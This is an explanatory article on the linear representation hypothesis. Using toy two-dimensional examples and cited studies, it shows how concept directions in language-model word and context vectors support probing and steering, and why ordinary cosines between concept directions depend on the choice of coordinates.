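# The geometry of concept directions in language models and the causal inner product

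## Words, contexts and concepts as vectors

A large language model predicts text one piece at a time. It turns the text so far into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, and compares that vector with a stored vector for each possible next word. Some contrasts of meaning or grammar, such as male/female or singular/plural, seem to correspond to directions among these vectors. For example, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman". The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode concepts this way. If it holds, people can detect or change a concept in a model's vectors with simple arithmetic.

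In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argued that the usual way of measuring angles between concept directions does not justify inferring that concepts at right angles are independent or that concepts at a narrow angle are related. They proposed a different way of measuring angles, the causal inner product.

### Tokens and the two kinds of vector

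A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Park and colleagues ran most of their experiments on LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. "King" and "queen" are each a single token, but the model splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so it has no single vector for that word. The French word "bas" is a token, but the model also uses it as the first piece of "basalt" and "basilica", so all three words share its vector.

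Let x be the text so far and y a possible next token. The model computes a context vector λ(x) from x in stages called layers. The vectors it computes along the way are called activations, and the context vector is the last of them. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, λ(x) is a list of 4,096 numbers. For each token y, the model also has a fixed word vector γ(y) of the same length. The technical papers call λ(x) the "embedding" and γ(y) the "unembedding", which can be confusing because older work uses "word embedding" for any fixed vector that stands for a word.

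The model scores each token by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. This sum is the dot product, λ(x)·γ(y). A rule called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The model raises e (about 2.72) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. For example, an invented model could have vectors of two numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens, "king", "queen" and their French equivalents "roi" and "reine". In this model, the text "Long live the" yields the context vector (1, −1).

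| Token | Word vector | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| king | (2, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 64% |
| queen | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.37 | 9% |
| roi | (3, 3) | 0 | 1.00 | 24% |
| reine | (2, 4) | −2 | 0.14 | 3% |

The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, because the total cancels. "Queen" scores 2 less than "king", so it is e² ≈ 7.4 times less likely, and the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, are −2. Subtracting the word vectors, (1, 2) − (2, 1) = (−1, 1), and taking the dot product of the result with the context vector gives the same number. In a given context, the choice between "king" and "queen" therefore depends only on the difference between their word vectors. This is why the subject deals mainly with differences between word vectors rather than with the vectors themselves.

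### Lengths, angles and covariance

The dot product also defines lengths and angles. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself. The step from "king" to "queen", (−1, 1), has length √2 ≈ 1.41, and the step from "king" to "roi", (1, 2), has length √5 ≈ 2.24. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For these two steps that is 1/(1.41 × 2.24) ≈ 0.32, an angle of about 72 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite direction, and 0 a right angle. The vectors (−2, 1) and (1, 2) are perpendicular, since their dot product is −2 + 2 = 0.

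An inner product is any rule of this kind that gives a number for two vectors and so defines lengths and angles. The most familiar is the dot product, also called the Euclidean inner product. A rule that doubles the product of the first entries is also valid. For the vectors (−1, 1) and (1, 2), it gives 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0, so they are perpendicular under this rule but not under the dot product.

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average product of their deviations from their respective averages. Over the four invented tokens, the first entries (2, 1, 3, 2) average 2 and the second entries (1, 2, 3, 4) average 2.5. The products of the deviations are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the covariance is 0.25, a weak tendency to rise together. An entry's covariance with itself is its variance, here 0.5 for the first and 1.25 for the second. A covariance matrix is the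 table of all these variances and covariances, and for the word vectors of LLaMA-2 it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

### King, queen and the analogy tests

Concept directions are older than large language models. In the early 2010s, researchers began training small networks to give each word a single fixed vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, describes the finding that subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a result whose nearest word is "Queen".

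Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) explained in *GloVe* why subtraction does this, and built a model on the explanation. They compared how often other words occur near "ice" and near "steam". "Solid" was 8.9 times as likely near "ice" as near "steam", "gas" was about 12 times as likely near "steam", and "water", which goes with both, had a ratio close to 1. The ratio of the two probabilities therefore isolates what distinguishes "ice" from "steam". They then fitted vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of co-occurrence counts, up to a constant for each word. A ratio of probabilities becomes a difference of logarithms, and hence a difference of vectors. The softmax rule turns log odds into differences of word vectors by the same algebra.

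A later theory, in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025), derives word analogies from the statistics of the text. It treats each word as a list of two-valued attributes (feminine or masculine, royal or not) and assumes that each attribute independently affects which other words the word occurs with. The probability that two words occur together is then a product with one factor per attribute. Its logarithm is a sum, and vectors built from that logarithm satisfy the king/queen equation exactly. The model also explains why deleting the co-occurrences of pairs such as "man" with "woman" and "king" with "queen" from the data doesn't destroy the analogies they exemplify, because the attribute still affects the statistics of every other word. The independence assumption holds only roughly in real text, though Korchinski and colleagues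 found good agreement with counts from Wikipedia.

The standard test of regularity in word vectors uses questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" The predicted answer is the word whose vector has the highest cosine with b − a + c. GloVe reached 75% on a set of 19,544 such questions. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced BATS, a larger and more balanced set with 99,200 questions on 40 relations. GloVe vectors newly trained with the original settings scored 80.4% on the old test but 28.5% on BATS. The old test had overstated the method's accuracy, as more than half of its questions about meaning concerned a single relation, that of capitals to countries. On BATS, inflections such as "strong"/"stronger" were easier, while only three of ten ways of deriving one word from another (such as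 "life"/"lifeless") reached 20%.

The scoring also has defects. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed the question's own words as answers and found that the nearest word to b − a + c was c in 93% of cases and b in another 5%. The usual practice is to exclude these words, but then the right answer may be chosen merely because it is a close neighbour of c. For plurals, Linzen got 70% right by ignoring a and b and picking the nearest neighbour of the singular noun. Reversing the questions also changed the results, which should not happen if the offsets are constant. For American cities and their states, accuracy fell from 69% to 17%.

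So a high score does not prove that the differences are parallel. A low score is also weak evidence if the test uses the wrong vectors. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) reports BATS scores of 14% for LLaMA-2 and 5% for LLaMA-3, compared with 35% for GloVe. But Mahajan and colleagues fed each word to the model on its own and took the final activation. That is a context vector for a one-word text, which the model computes to predict what follows, so the scores don't show how the word vectors γ(y) are arranged. Park and colleagues tested this more directly by taking the differences between word vectors for many pairs, many of them from BATS, and checking whether those differences point the same way.

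### Concepts, counterfactual pairs and separability

Testing whether concepts are directions requires a definition of a concept. Park and colleagues took theirs from *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (2023), an earlier paper, co-authored by Veitch, on systems that generate images from text. A concept is a factor of variation that one can change in isolation. For example, one can change an output from English to French and keep its meaning, or change it from being about a man to being about a woman and keep its language. Formally, a concept is a hidden variable W that the context influences and that in turn influences the output. In a talk on this work, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) added that these variables need not be real to the model, as long as people can articulate them.

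Park and colleagues considered only binary concepts, with the values 0 and 1 in a fixed order. For male⇒female, 0 is male and 1 is female, and the reverse concept, female⇒male, has the opposite sign. They also assumed that a word determines the concept's value, as "king" implies male. A concept then amounts to a collection of counterfactual pairs (Y(0), Y(1)), each consisting of two words that differ only in that concept, such as ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen").

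This definition has to be narrow because the theorems rest on it. It suits grammar, gender and translation, but not everything that researchers look for inside models. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give the example of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. There is no obvious word that differs from "Golden Gate Bridge" only in that concept.

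Two concepts W and Z are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense, that is, if there is an output Y(w, z) for each w and each z. Gender and the choice between English and French pass:

| | Male | Female |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | king | queen |
| French | roi | reine |

The concepts English⇒French and English⇒Russian cannot be varied independently. Their four combinations are English and English, English and Russian, French and English, and French and Russian. "King" fits the first, but no word fits the others, because it would have to belong to two languages at once. Changing a word from English to French also removes the English starting point that the second concept needs.

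Separability depends on which combinations of concepts are possible, not on how often they occur. If most French text were about men, gender and language would be correlated, but all four words in the table would still exist, so the concepts would still be separable.

### Three meanings of "linear"

Veitch said in the talk that the original aim was to find out whether the linear representation hypothesis is true, but that the question soon became what the hypothesis means. The literature contained at least three answers, and it was not obvious that they were related.

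The oldest notion of a linear concept, which Park and colleagues call the subspace notion, comes from word analogies. A concept is linear in this sense if the differences within its counterfactual pairs share a direction. In the invented model, for example, "queen" minus "king" and "reine" minus "roi" are both (−1, 1).

On the measurement notion, a concept is linear if a linear probe can read it. A probe is a list of weights, one for each entry of a context vector or activation. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results gives the log odds that, say, the next word will be French and not English. People usually fit the weights to labelled examples. A probe that works shows that the information is there in a simple form, but does not by itself show that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates these two claims.

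The intervention notion requires a fixed steering vector that, when added to the context vector or to an activation, changes the concept without changing other concepts. In the invented model, adding (−2, 1) to the context vector (1, −1) gives (−1, 0), which changes the gender of the likely next word but not its language. The probability of "queen" rises from 9% to 53% and that of "king" drops from 64% to 20%, while the two French words keep their combined probability of 27%.

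In this toy case, the gender step that the word pairs share, (−1, 1), is the wrong vector to steer with because it is not perpendicular to the step from English to French. Adding it changes the context vector to (0, 0), so all four tokens get 25% and the share of French rises to 50%.

Real models show a similar effect. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) examined pairs of semantic features in the word embeddings of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The larger the cosine between two feature directions, the more a word's position along one affected the model's judgement of that word on the other. These side effects averaged 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, and they were also substantial in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models. The study used the ordinary cosine, so ordinary angles do carry some information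 in practice, even if the theory does not guarantee it.

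## From word pairs to a direction that measures and steers

In the last example, steering with the gender step between words also shifted the language, while adding (−2, 1) changed only the gender. Park and colleagues explain such cases by giving each concept two directions. They prove that the direction from pairs of words measures the concept and the direction from pairs of contexts steers it. The proofs use only the softmax rule and some algebra.

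### The word-side direction

Let W be a concept and let (Y(0), Y(1)) be any of its counterfactual pairs, such as ("king", "queen") or ("man", "woman"). W has a word-side direction γ̄_W if every pair satisfies

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α γ̄_W, with α > 0.

The number α can differ from pair to pair, so the step from "king" to "queen" may be longer than the step from "man" to "woman", but both must point the same way. Doubling γ̄_W and halving every α leaves their products unchanged, so the definition determines the direction of γ̄_W but not its length.

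Because α has to be positive, the order of the words matters, so some relations fail the definition. "Possible" and "impossible" are opposites of each other, so a direction for "opposite" would have to point the same way as its own negative. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, give this as their reason for not expecting vector arithmetic to work on opposites. Fixing the order, for instance by always putting the word with "un-" or "im-" second, removes the problem.

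A second invented model makes the definitions easy to check. It has four words in two dimensions:

| | Male | Female |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | king (−1, −1) | queen (1, −1) |
| French | roi (−1, 1) | reine (1, 1) |

"Queen" minus "king" is (2, 0), and so is "reine" minus "roi". The word-side direction of male⇒female is therefore (1, 0), with α = 2 for both pairs. Likewise, "roi" minus "king" and "reine" minus "queen" are both (0, 2), so the direction of English⇒French is (0, 1).

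### The measurement theorem

By the measurement theorem, if W has a word-side direction γ̄_W, then in any context x the log odds of Y(1) over Y(0), the two words of a pair, are α λ(x)·γ̄_W.

The proof starts from the fact that the softmax total cancels from the ratio of any two words' probabilities, which leaves only the difference between their word vectors:

log [P(Y(1) | x) / P(Y(0) | x)]

= λ(x)·[γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0))]

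= α λ(x)·γ̄_W

Only the last line uses the definition, and what it adds is that one direction serves for all the pairs of a concept.

Suppose some text gives the context vector (1, 0.5) in the four-word model. The log odds of "queen" over "king" are 2 × (1, 0.5)·(1, 0) = 2. If the next word is one of these two, it is "queen" with 88% probability. The log odds of "reine" over "roi" are also 2. If the model also had "man" and "woman", with a step of (3, 0) from the first to the second, the log odds of "woman" over "man" would be 3. In every context, they would be 1.5 times the log odds of "queen" over "king".

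The converse is also true. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved that two word differences are parallel if and only if the log odds of the two pairs are proportional in every context. If the log odds are always proportional, with a factor β, then the first difference minus β times the second has a dot product of zero with every context vector. This remainder doesn't affect predictions, so Marconato and colleagues ignore it when judging whether the two differences are parallel.

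This makes exact parallelism a very strong condition. A text about a beehive that has lost its ruler makes "queen" much more likely than "king". If "queen" minus "king" were exactly parallel to "woman" minus "man", the same text would also have to make "woman" more likely than "man", although it has nothing to do with women. The condition also doesn't depend on meaning, so, as Marconato and colleagues point out, the differences between pairs of random strings of letters and digits could be parallel too if their probabilities satisfied it.

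The theorem applies only to the last vector the model computes. Lee and colleagues criticise using such results to justify linear methods at earlier layers, where the activations still have to pass through the rest of the network before the softmax rule applies.

### Why a trained probe can give a different direction

The expression α λ(x)·γ̄_W is a linear probe that has not been fitted to labelled contexts. This matters when concepts are correlated, as in Park and colleagues' example of French text that is disproportionately about men. A probe trained to detect gender could treat French as evidence of maleness, whereas the word-side direction would not.

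A simple way to make a probe is to subtract the average context vector of texts about men from that of texts about women. Suppose that in the four-word model, the context vectors of these texts have −1 or 1 in each entry, and that 80 of 100 texts about men are in French, compared with 20 of 100 about women. The average is (−1, 0.6) for men and (1, −0.6) for women, so the probe is (2, −1.2). The context vector (0, −1), which is English and neutral in gender, has a score of 1.2 with this probe, which is on the female side, but 0 with the word-side direction (1, 0).

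Probes fit by regression can have the same problem. If the labels describe the text and the gender entry is a noisy guide to them, the language entry also helps predict them, so the regression gives it some weight. This helps when guessing the gender of people in similar texts, but it is a problem if someone treats the probe's weights as the model's representation of gender or uses them to steer. Park and colleagues suggest that one might see the word-side direction as an ideal probe because it leaves out such correlations.

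Lee and colleagues note, however, that ordinary probing learns both a direction and a threshold from examples, while the measurement theorem fixes the direction in advance and has no threshold. Its zero point is where the two words of a pair are equally likely. The theorem therefore covers ordinary probing only when the learned direction matches the word-side one.

A trained probe also needs the assumption that its reading determines the probability of the concept for every possible context vector. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) start from this assumption in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* and describe it as stringent, because people train probes on limited data and have no guarantee that the relation holds elsewhere. The word-side direction doesn't need this assumption, because the measurement theorem follows algebraically for every context vector if the word pairs are parallel.

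But it applies only to concepts that have word pairs. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give truthfulness as a counterexample. "The earth is flat" is untrue, but no single token in it is untrue, and no pair of tokens has truth as its difference. For such concepts, researchers have to work from whole contexts.

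### The context-side direction

Steering requires a vector to add to λ(x), and Park and colleagues define it from differences between context vectors. In their example, the openings "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," should lead the model to predict different genders in what follows but otherwise have the same effect.

Formally, let λ₀ and λ₁ be two context vectors such that

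P(W = 1 | λ₁) > P(W = 1 | λ₀)

and, for every concept Z that is causally separable from W,

P(W, Z | λ₁) / P(W, Z | λ₀) = P(W | λ₁) / P(W | λ₀).

W has a context-side direction λ̄_W if λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ̄_W for all such pairs of contexts.

The inequality ensures that the change of context makes the concept more likely. The equation ensures that it leaves other concepts alone. Since P(W, Z | λ) equals P(W | λ) times P(Z | W, λ), the equation reduces to

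P(Z | W, λ₁) = P(Z | W, λ₀).

If W is gender and Z is language, the share of French among the female words must be the same in both contexts, and so must the share of French among the male words.

In the four-word model, the context vectors (1, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.5) meet both conditions. The probability of a female word rises from 88% in the first context to 95% in the second, while French words make up 73% of each gender's probability in both contexts. The two vectors differ by (0.5, 0), so the context-side direction of male⇒female is (1, 0). The context vectors (1, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.8) do not qualify, because the share of French rises from 73% to 83%.

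Park and colleagues acknowledge that real pairs of contexts that meet these conditions are hard to find. For example, replacing "He" with "She" in the sentence about the monarch may also make the twentieth century a more likely subject than the twelfth. The definition rules out a change in any separable concept, including those no one has thought to check.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) contains versions of both definitions for a mathematical model in which hidden concepts generate the text. In that paper, a concept has a "matched" representation if its word-side and context-side directions coincide. The two directions coincide in the four-word model, but only because of where the four words happen to lie.

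### How the two directions are related

A lemma connects the two definitions. If W has a context-side direction, and W and Z are causally separable concepts with word-side directions, then

λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0.

The proof for gender and language shows how the general case works. Take two context vectors λ₀ and λ₁ that meet the conditions for gender, and suppose that the next word is "king", "queen", "roi" or "reine". The share of French among the male words is the same in both contexts. The only male words are "king" and "roi", so the log odds of "roi" over "king" are the same too. By the measurement theorem, these log odds are α λ₀·γ̄_Z in one context and α λ₁·γ̄_Z in the other, where γ̄_Z is the word-side direction of English⇒French. Subtracting gives

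α (λ₁ − λ₀)·γ̄_Z = 0,

and since α is positive, (λ₁ − λ₀)·γ̄_Z must be zero.

The probability of a female word is higher in λ₁. Because the split between the languages within each gender has not changed, "queen" must have become more probable relative to "king", and "reine" relative to "roi". The measurement theorem gives α (λ₁ − λ₀)·γ̄_W > 0, where γ̄_W is the word-side direction of male⇒female. By definition, λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ̄_W, so the same two results hold for λ̄_W, which proves the lemma.

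The lemma explains the steering example at the end of the previous section. In that model, the word-side directions were (−1, 1) for gender and (1, 2) for language. The vector (−2, 1) has a product of 3 with the gender direction and 0 with the language direction, as the lemma requires. The word-side gender direction has a product of 1 with the language direction, so adding it to the context vector also made French more likely.

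With enough concepts, one can also use the lemma in reverse to calculate a context-side direction from word-side ones. In two dimensions, one separable concept is enough. The vectors perpendicular to (1, 2) all lie on the line through (−2, 1), and requiring a positive product with (−1, 1) selects (−2, 1) over (2, −1). In d dimensions, the calculation requires d − 1 concepts separable from W. Their word-side directions and γ̄_W must together form a basis, so that every vector is a unique combination of them. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, that would be 4,095 concepts. Finding that many from word pairs is impractical, and Park and colleagues use the causal inner product to calculate one direction from the other without them.

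Both products in the lemma combine a context-side vector with a word-side vector. The model performs the same operation when it scores a word, so a zero product can be interpreted in terms of the model's output. The model does not compute dot products between two word-side directions.

### The intervention theorem

The lemma makes it easy to work out what happens when someone adds c λ̄_W to a context vector λ, where c is any number. For two words that differ only in Z, the log odds become

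α (λ + c λ̄_W)·γ̄_Z = α λ·γ̄_Z + α c λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = α λ·γ̄_Z,

because λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0. They do not depend on c. For two words that differ only in W, the log odds become

α (λ + c λ̄_W)·γ̄_W = α λ·γ̄_W + α c λ̄_W·γ̄_W,

which increases with c, because λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0. This is the intervention theorem. Adding the context-side direction of a concept raises the odds of the words that have it over their counterparts, and leaves the odds between words that differ only in a separable concept unchanged.

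In the four-word model, adding (0.5, 0) to the earlier starting point (1, 0.5) gives (1.5, 0.5). The log odds of "queen" over "king" rise from 2 to 3, and the log odds of "roi" over "king" stay at 1.

| Word | Probability at (1, 0.5) | Probability at (1.5, 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| king | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| queen | 23.7% | 25.6% |
| roi | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| reine | 64.4% | 69.6% |

Steering moves probability from "king" to "queen" and from "roi" to "reine", but not between English and French. The two French words have a combined probability of 73.1% both before and after steering.

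The result holds however large c is, even if no text would produce the vector λ + c λ̄_W, because the output is computed from the context vector by the softmax rule alone, and that rule is the same for every vector. An unusual activation at an earlier layer would still have to pass through the later layers, and the theorem does not cover how they would affect it.

### Fixed odds do not mean fixed probabilities

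Each of the four words belongs to a gender pair and a language pair. A real vocabulary also contains many words that belong to neither, and the intervention theorem does not limit how the intervention changes their probabilities.

Suppose we add a fifth word, "crown", to the four-word model, with the word vector (3, −4). At (1, 0.5), "crown" has a probability of 28% and "queen" has 17%. Adding (0.5, 0) to steer the model toward "queen" instead lowers "queen" to 12% and raises "crown" to 53%. The log odds of "queen" over "king" still rise from 2 to 3, and those of "roi" over "king" stay at 1, as the theorem requires.

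In the 2026 paper, Park and colleagues raise this objection to the earlier work, which three of the four had written. They argue that tests of steering should measure probabilities as well as log odds. In one example, they gave the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 a sentence ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and" and tried to change the predicted verb from a form like "maintain" to one like "maintains". As they added larger multiples of a probe's weights to the context vector, much of the probability went to unrelated words such as "to" before the target form became the most likely.

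They attribute such failures partly to adding the wrong kind of vector. A probe's weights are meant to be multiplied with a context vector, and adding them to one may not make sense. Their alternative, dual steering, looks for the context vector that gives the desired probe reading with the least change to the model's whole output distribution.

Differences between contexts worked better under plain addition. Park and colleagues averaged the change in the context vector between texts such as "He is the" and "She is the", and added the result. For several concepts, this kept the total probability of the counterfactual pairs roughly constant, so little probability moved to other words, although the ranking of unrelated words could still change considerably. This result fits with the use of context differences in the definition of λ̄_W.

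### Word pairs that fit several concepts

The word-side definition starts from a list of word pairs for each concept, but the same pair can illustrate several concepts. Nguyen and Leng observe that ("king", "queen") could represent male⇒female, a change from words beginning with "k" to words beginning with "q", or a step down in playing card rank.

If the definition held exactly, this overlap would make the gender direction and the k⇒q direction the same, because the single vector "queen" minus "king" would be a positive multiple of both. The step from "man" to "woman" would then be parallel to the step from "kit" to "quit". Absurdly, by the measurement theorem, any text that made "woman" more likely than "man" would also have to make "quit" more likely than "kit".

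Averaging over many pairs reduces the influence of each pair's accidental differences. For example, "man" and "woman" or "actor" and "actress" also differ in gender, but not in the initial letters or card values that separate "king" from "queen". Averaging works better for some concepts than for others, since Park and colleagues had 63 pairs for singular⇒plural but only 11 for male⇒female and 4 for pronoun⇒possessive.

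Averaging keeps any difference that all the pairs share. Nearly every regular English plural adds an "s", so the average step from singular to plural may contain spelling as well as number. Feucht and colleagues found evidence of such mixing in the activations of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and took the activation at the word's last token. They checked whether, for example, the vector for "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" was closest to the vector for "Beijing".

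Accuracy was 47% with the raw activations. Multiplying them by a matrix built from 80 attention heads known for copying the meanings of words raised accuracy to 80%. Attention heads are the parts of the model that carry information from one token to another. Heads that copy exact tokens worked better for changes of spelling such as "code" to "coding". Plural nouns worked with either set of heads, but verb forms such as "searches" worked only with the set that copies tokens. So the step from "cow" to "cows" seems to contain a part for meaning and a part for spelling. These activations come from inside the network, so the result does not show that the word vectors γ(y) mix meaning and spelling in the same way. If they do, the list of word pairs would not reveal it.

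Tokens such as "bas" are also ambiguous because they can begin other words. Park and colleagues had no way to correct for this, and say it adds a lot of noise to the results.

### When the pairs are only roughly parallel

Park and colleagues expect the differences within a concept's word pairs to align with a common direction more closely than the differences between random words do, but they do not expect them to be exactly parallel. This condition is much weaker than the definition, and the theorems do not follow from it.

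One can see what goes wrong by writing the difference within a pair as α γ̄_W + ε, where ε is the part that does not fit. The log odds are then

α λ(x)·γ̄_W + λ(x)·ε.

The error λ(x)·ε depends on the context, so it can be large even when ε is small. Suppose that "reine" in the four-word model were at (1, 1.4) instead of (1, 1). The step from "roi" to "reine" would be (2, 0.4), only 11 degrees from the step from "king" to "queen". In the context (1, 0.5), the log odds of "reine" over "roi" would be 2.2, close to the 2 for "queen" over "king". But they would be 4 at (1, 5), a strongly French context, and 0 at (1, −5), a strongly English one, while the log odds of "queen" over "king" would stay at 2.

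The error also affects steering. Adding (0, 1) to make the output more French would raise the log odds of "reine" over "roi" by 0.4, so changing the language would also shift the output toward the female word. The size of this effect in a real model depends on how large the errors are in the contexts people use, and the proofs don't bound these errors.

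## Why the training objective does not fix the angle between two concepts

In the four-word model, the steps for gender and language meet at a right angle. Different numbers in the word vectors could give exactly the same predictions with a different angle. Park and colleagues show that this is true of any model that scores words with a dot product and a softmax.

### The same predictions in new coordinates

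Take any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo, and any fixed vector β. Replace every word vector γ(y) by Aγ(y) + β and every context vector λ by A⁻ᵀλ. Here A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose, the matrix that undoes A with its rows and columns swapped. The new score of a word y is

(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ(y) + β) = λ·γ(y) + (A⁻ᵀλ)·β,

because the A⁻ᵀ on one side cancels the A on the other. The extra term depends on the context but is the same for every word, so it cancels when softmax divides by the total. Every probability in every context stays the same.

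For example, let β be zero and let A add the second entry of each word vector to the first, so that (a, b) becomes (a + b, b). The inverse transpose of A then turns a context vector (a, b) into (a, b − a), so (1, 0.5) becomes (1, −0.5).

| Word | Old vector | New vector | Score in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| king | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | −1.5 |
| queen | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| roi | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | −0.5 |
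| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1.5 |

The gender step is (2, 0) in both versions. The language step was (0, 2) and is now (2, 2), so the two steps meet at 45 degrees instead of 90. If A added ten times the second entry to the first, the language step would be (20, 2), less than 6 degrees from the gender step. If A subtracted the second entry from the first, the angle would be 135 degrees. Different choices of A can produce any angle between 0 and 180 degrees.

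The shift β cancels when we subtract one word vector from another, so it doesn't affect steps, but it does affect the angles between the word vectors themselves. In the old coordinates, "king" and "reine" point in opposite directions. Adding (3, 3) to every word moves them to (2, 2) and (4, 4), which point the same way. Park and colleagues therefore define inner products only for differences between word vectors.

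Training adjusts a model to raise the probability of the tokens that come next in the training text. This objective depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions of the four-word model. For LLaMA-2, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, A has about 16.8 million entries, and almost any values for them leave the probabilities unchanged. A cosine of 0 or 0.7 between two concept directions is therefore not, on its own, evidence of how the model relates the concepts.

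Parallel steps stay parallel, because the same matrix multiplies them all. Marconato and colleagues prove that if two models make identical predictions in every context, an invertible matrix turns the vectors of one into those of the other, apart from a shift. The theorem assumes that the two models' vectors have the same number of entries, and that their context vectors, and the differences between their word vectors, together reach every direction of the space. Under these conditions, if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, it is parallel in the other too. Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models with different numbers of entries by comparing only the parts of the vectors that affect predictions. No two real models agree exactly in every context, so the theorem describes an ideal case. In that case, a model's predictions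 determine whether a concept has a direction, but not the angle between two such directions.

### Probes and steering vectors change in opposite ways

The change of coordinates also separates the two directions of a single concept. In the old coordinates, the word-side and context-side directions of gender were both (1, 0). The change multiplies word-side directions by A and context-side directions by A⁻ᵀ, so the word-side direction is still (1, 0) but the context-side direction is now (1, −1).

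As in the first invented model, steering with the word-side direction now also changes the language. Adding (0.5, 0) to the context vector (1, −0.5) raises the combined probability of the French words from 73% to 88%, while adding (0.5, −0.5) leaves it at 73%.

A steering vector is like a distance in metres, and a probe is like a price per metre. Switching to centimetres multiplies the distance by 100 and divides the price by 100, so their product, the total cost, stays the same. But adding a price per metre to a distance makes no sense. Park and colleagues objected in 2026 to steering with a probe's weights because of this "type mismatch", which is harmless only if the ordinary dot product is the right geometry.

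Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that there is no general way to convert probes into steering vectors. In two or more dimensions, the only rule that is consistent under every invertible change of coordinates returns the zero vector for every probe. Choosing an inner product provides a conversion, but it is consistent only under coordinate changes that preserve that inner product. Probes and steering vectors are easy to confuse because software stores both as lists of numbers of the same length.

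Linear probes can read two features perfectly even when the feature vectors are not perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) studies activations that are sums of feature vectors, so a text that is happy and about a cat has the activation a_cat + a_happy. The probe b_cat reads its feature correctly if b_cat·a_cat is 1 and b_cat·a_happy is 0. For example, a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but the probes b_cat = (1, −1) and b_happy = (0, 1) read both features perfectly.

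Garg and colleagues go on to construct more extreme cases. They start with many nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ of length 1, one for each feature, and two further vectors p and q that are nearly perpendicular to these and to each other. For some number t, they set

aᵢ = cᵢ + tp and bᵢ = cᵢ + tq.

The product bᵢ·aⱼ is then close to cᵢ·cⱼ, because p and q contribute almost nothing to it. It is about 1 for a feature and its own probe and about 0 otherwise, so the probes still work as long as few features are active at once. But all the feature vectors share the large component tp. With t = 3, two different feature vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, and a feature vector and its own probe have a cosine of only about 0.1. Increasing t raises the first cosine and lowers the second.

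The vectors in this construction are long, about 3.2 for t = 3. The dot product of a feature vector and its probe must be about 1, and it equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If neither length exceeds 1, the cosine must therefore be close to 1. Garg and colleagues prove that when lengths are near 1 and reading errors are small, each feature's vector and probe point in nearly the same direction, and different features are nearly perpendicular. These results show that accurate probes alone are not evidence that features are perpendicular, but they do not establish which arrangements trained models have.

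### When a cosine is meaningful

Yao and colleagues argue that anyone who makes a claim about a model's geometry should state which changes of coordinates they count as only redescribing the model. The more changes they include, the fewer geometric properties stay the same under all of them.

| Permitted changes, besides shifts | Properties of steps that survive |
| --- | --- |
| Any invertible matrix | Being parallel; the number of dimensions they span |
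| Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | Also angles and cosines |
| Rotations and reflections only | Also lengths |

The cosine between two directions is meaningful only if rotations, reflections and uniform scaling are the sole changes of coordinates that count as redescribing the same model. Researchers cannot always assume this, because a model's design may allow other changes that leave its outputs the same.

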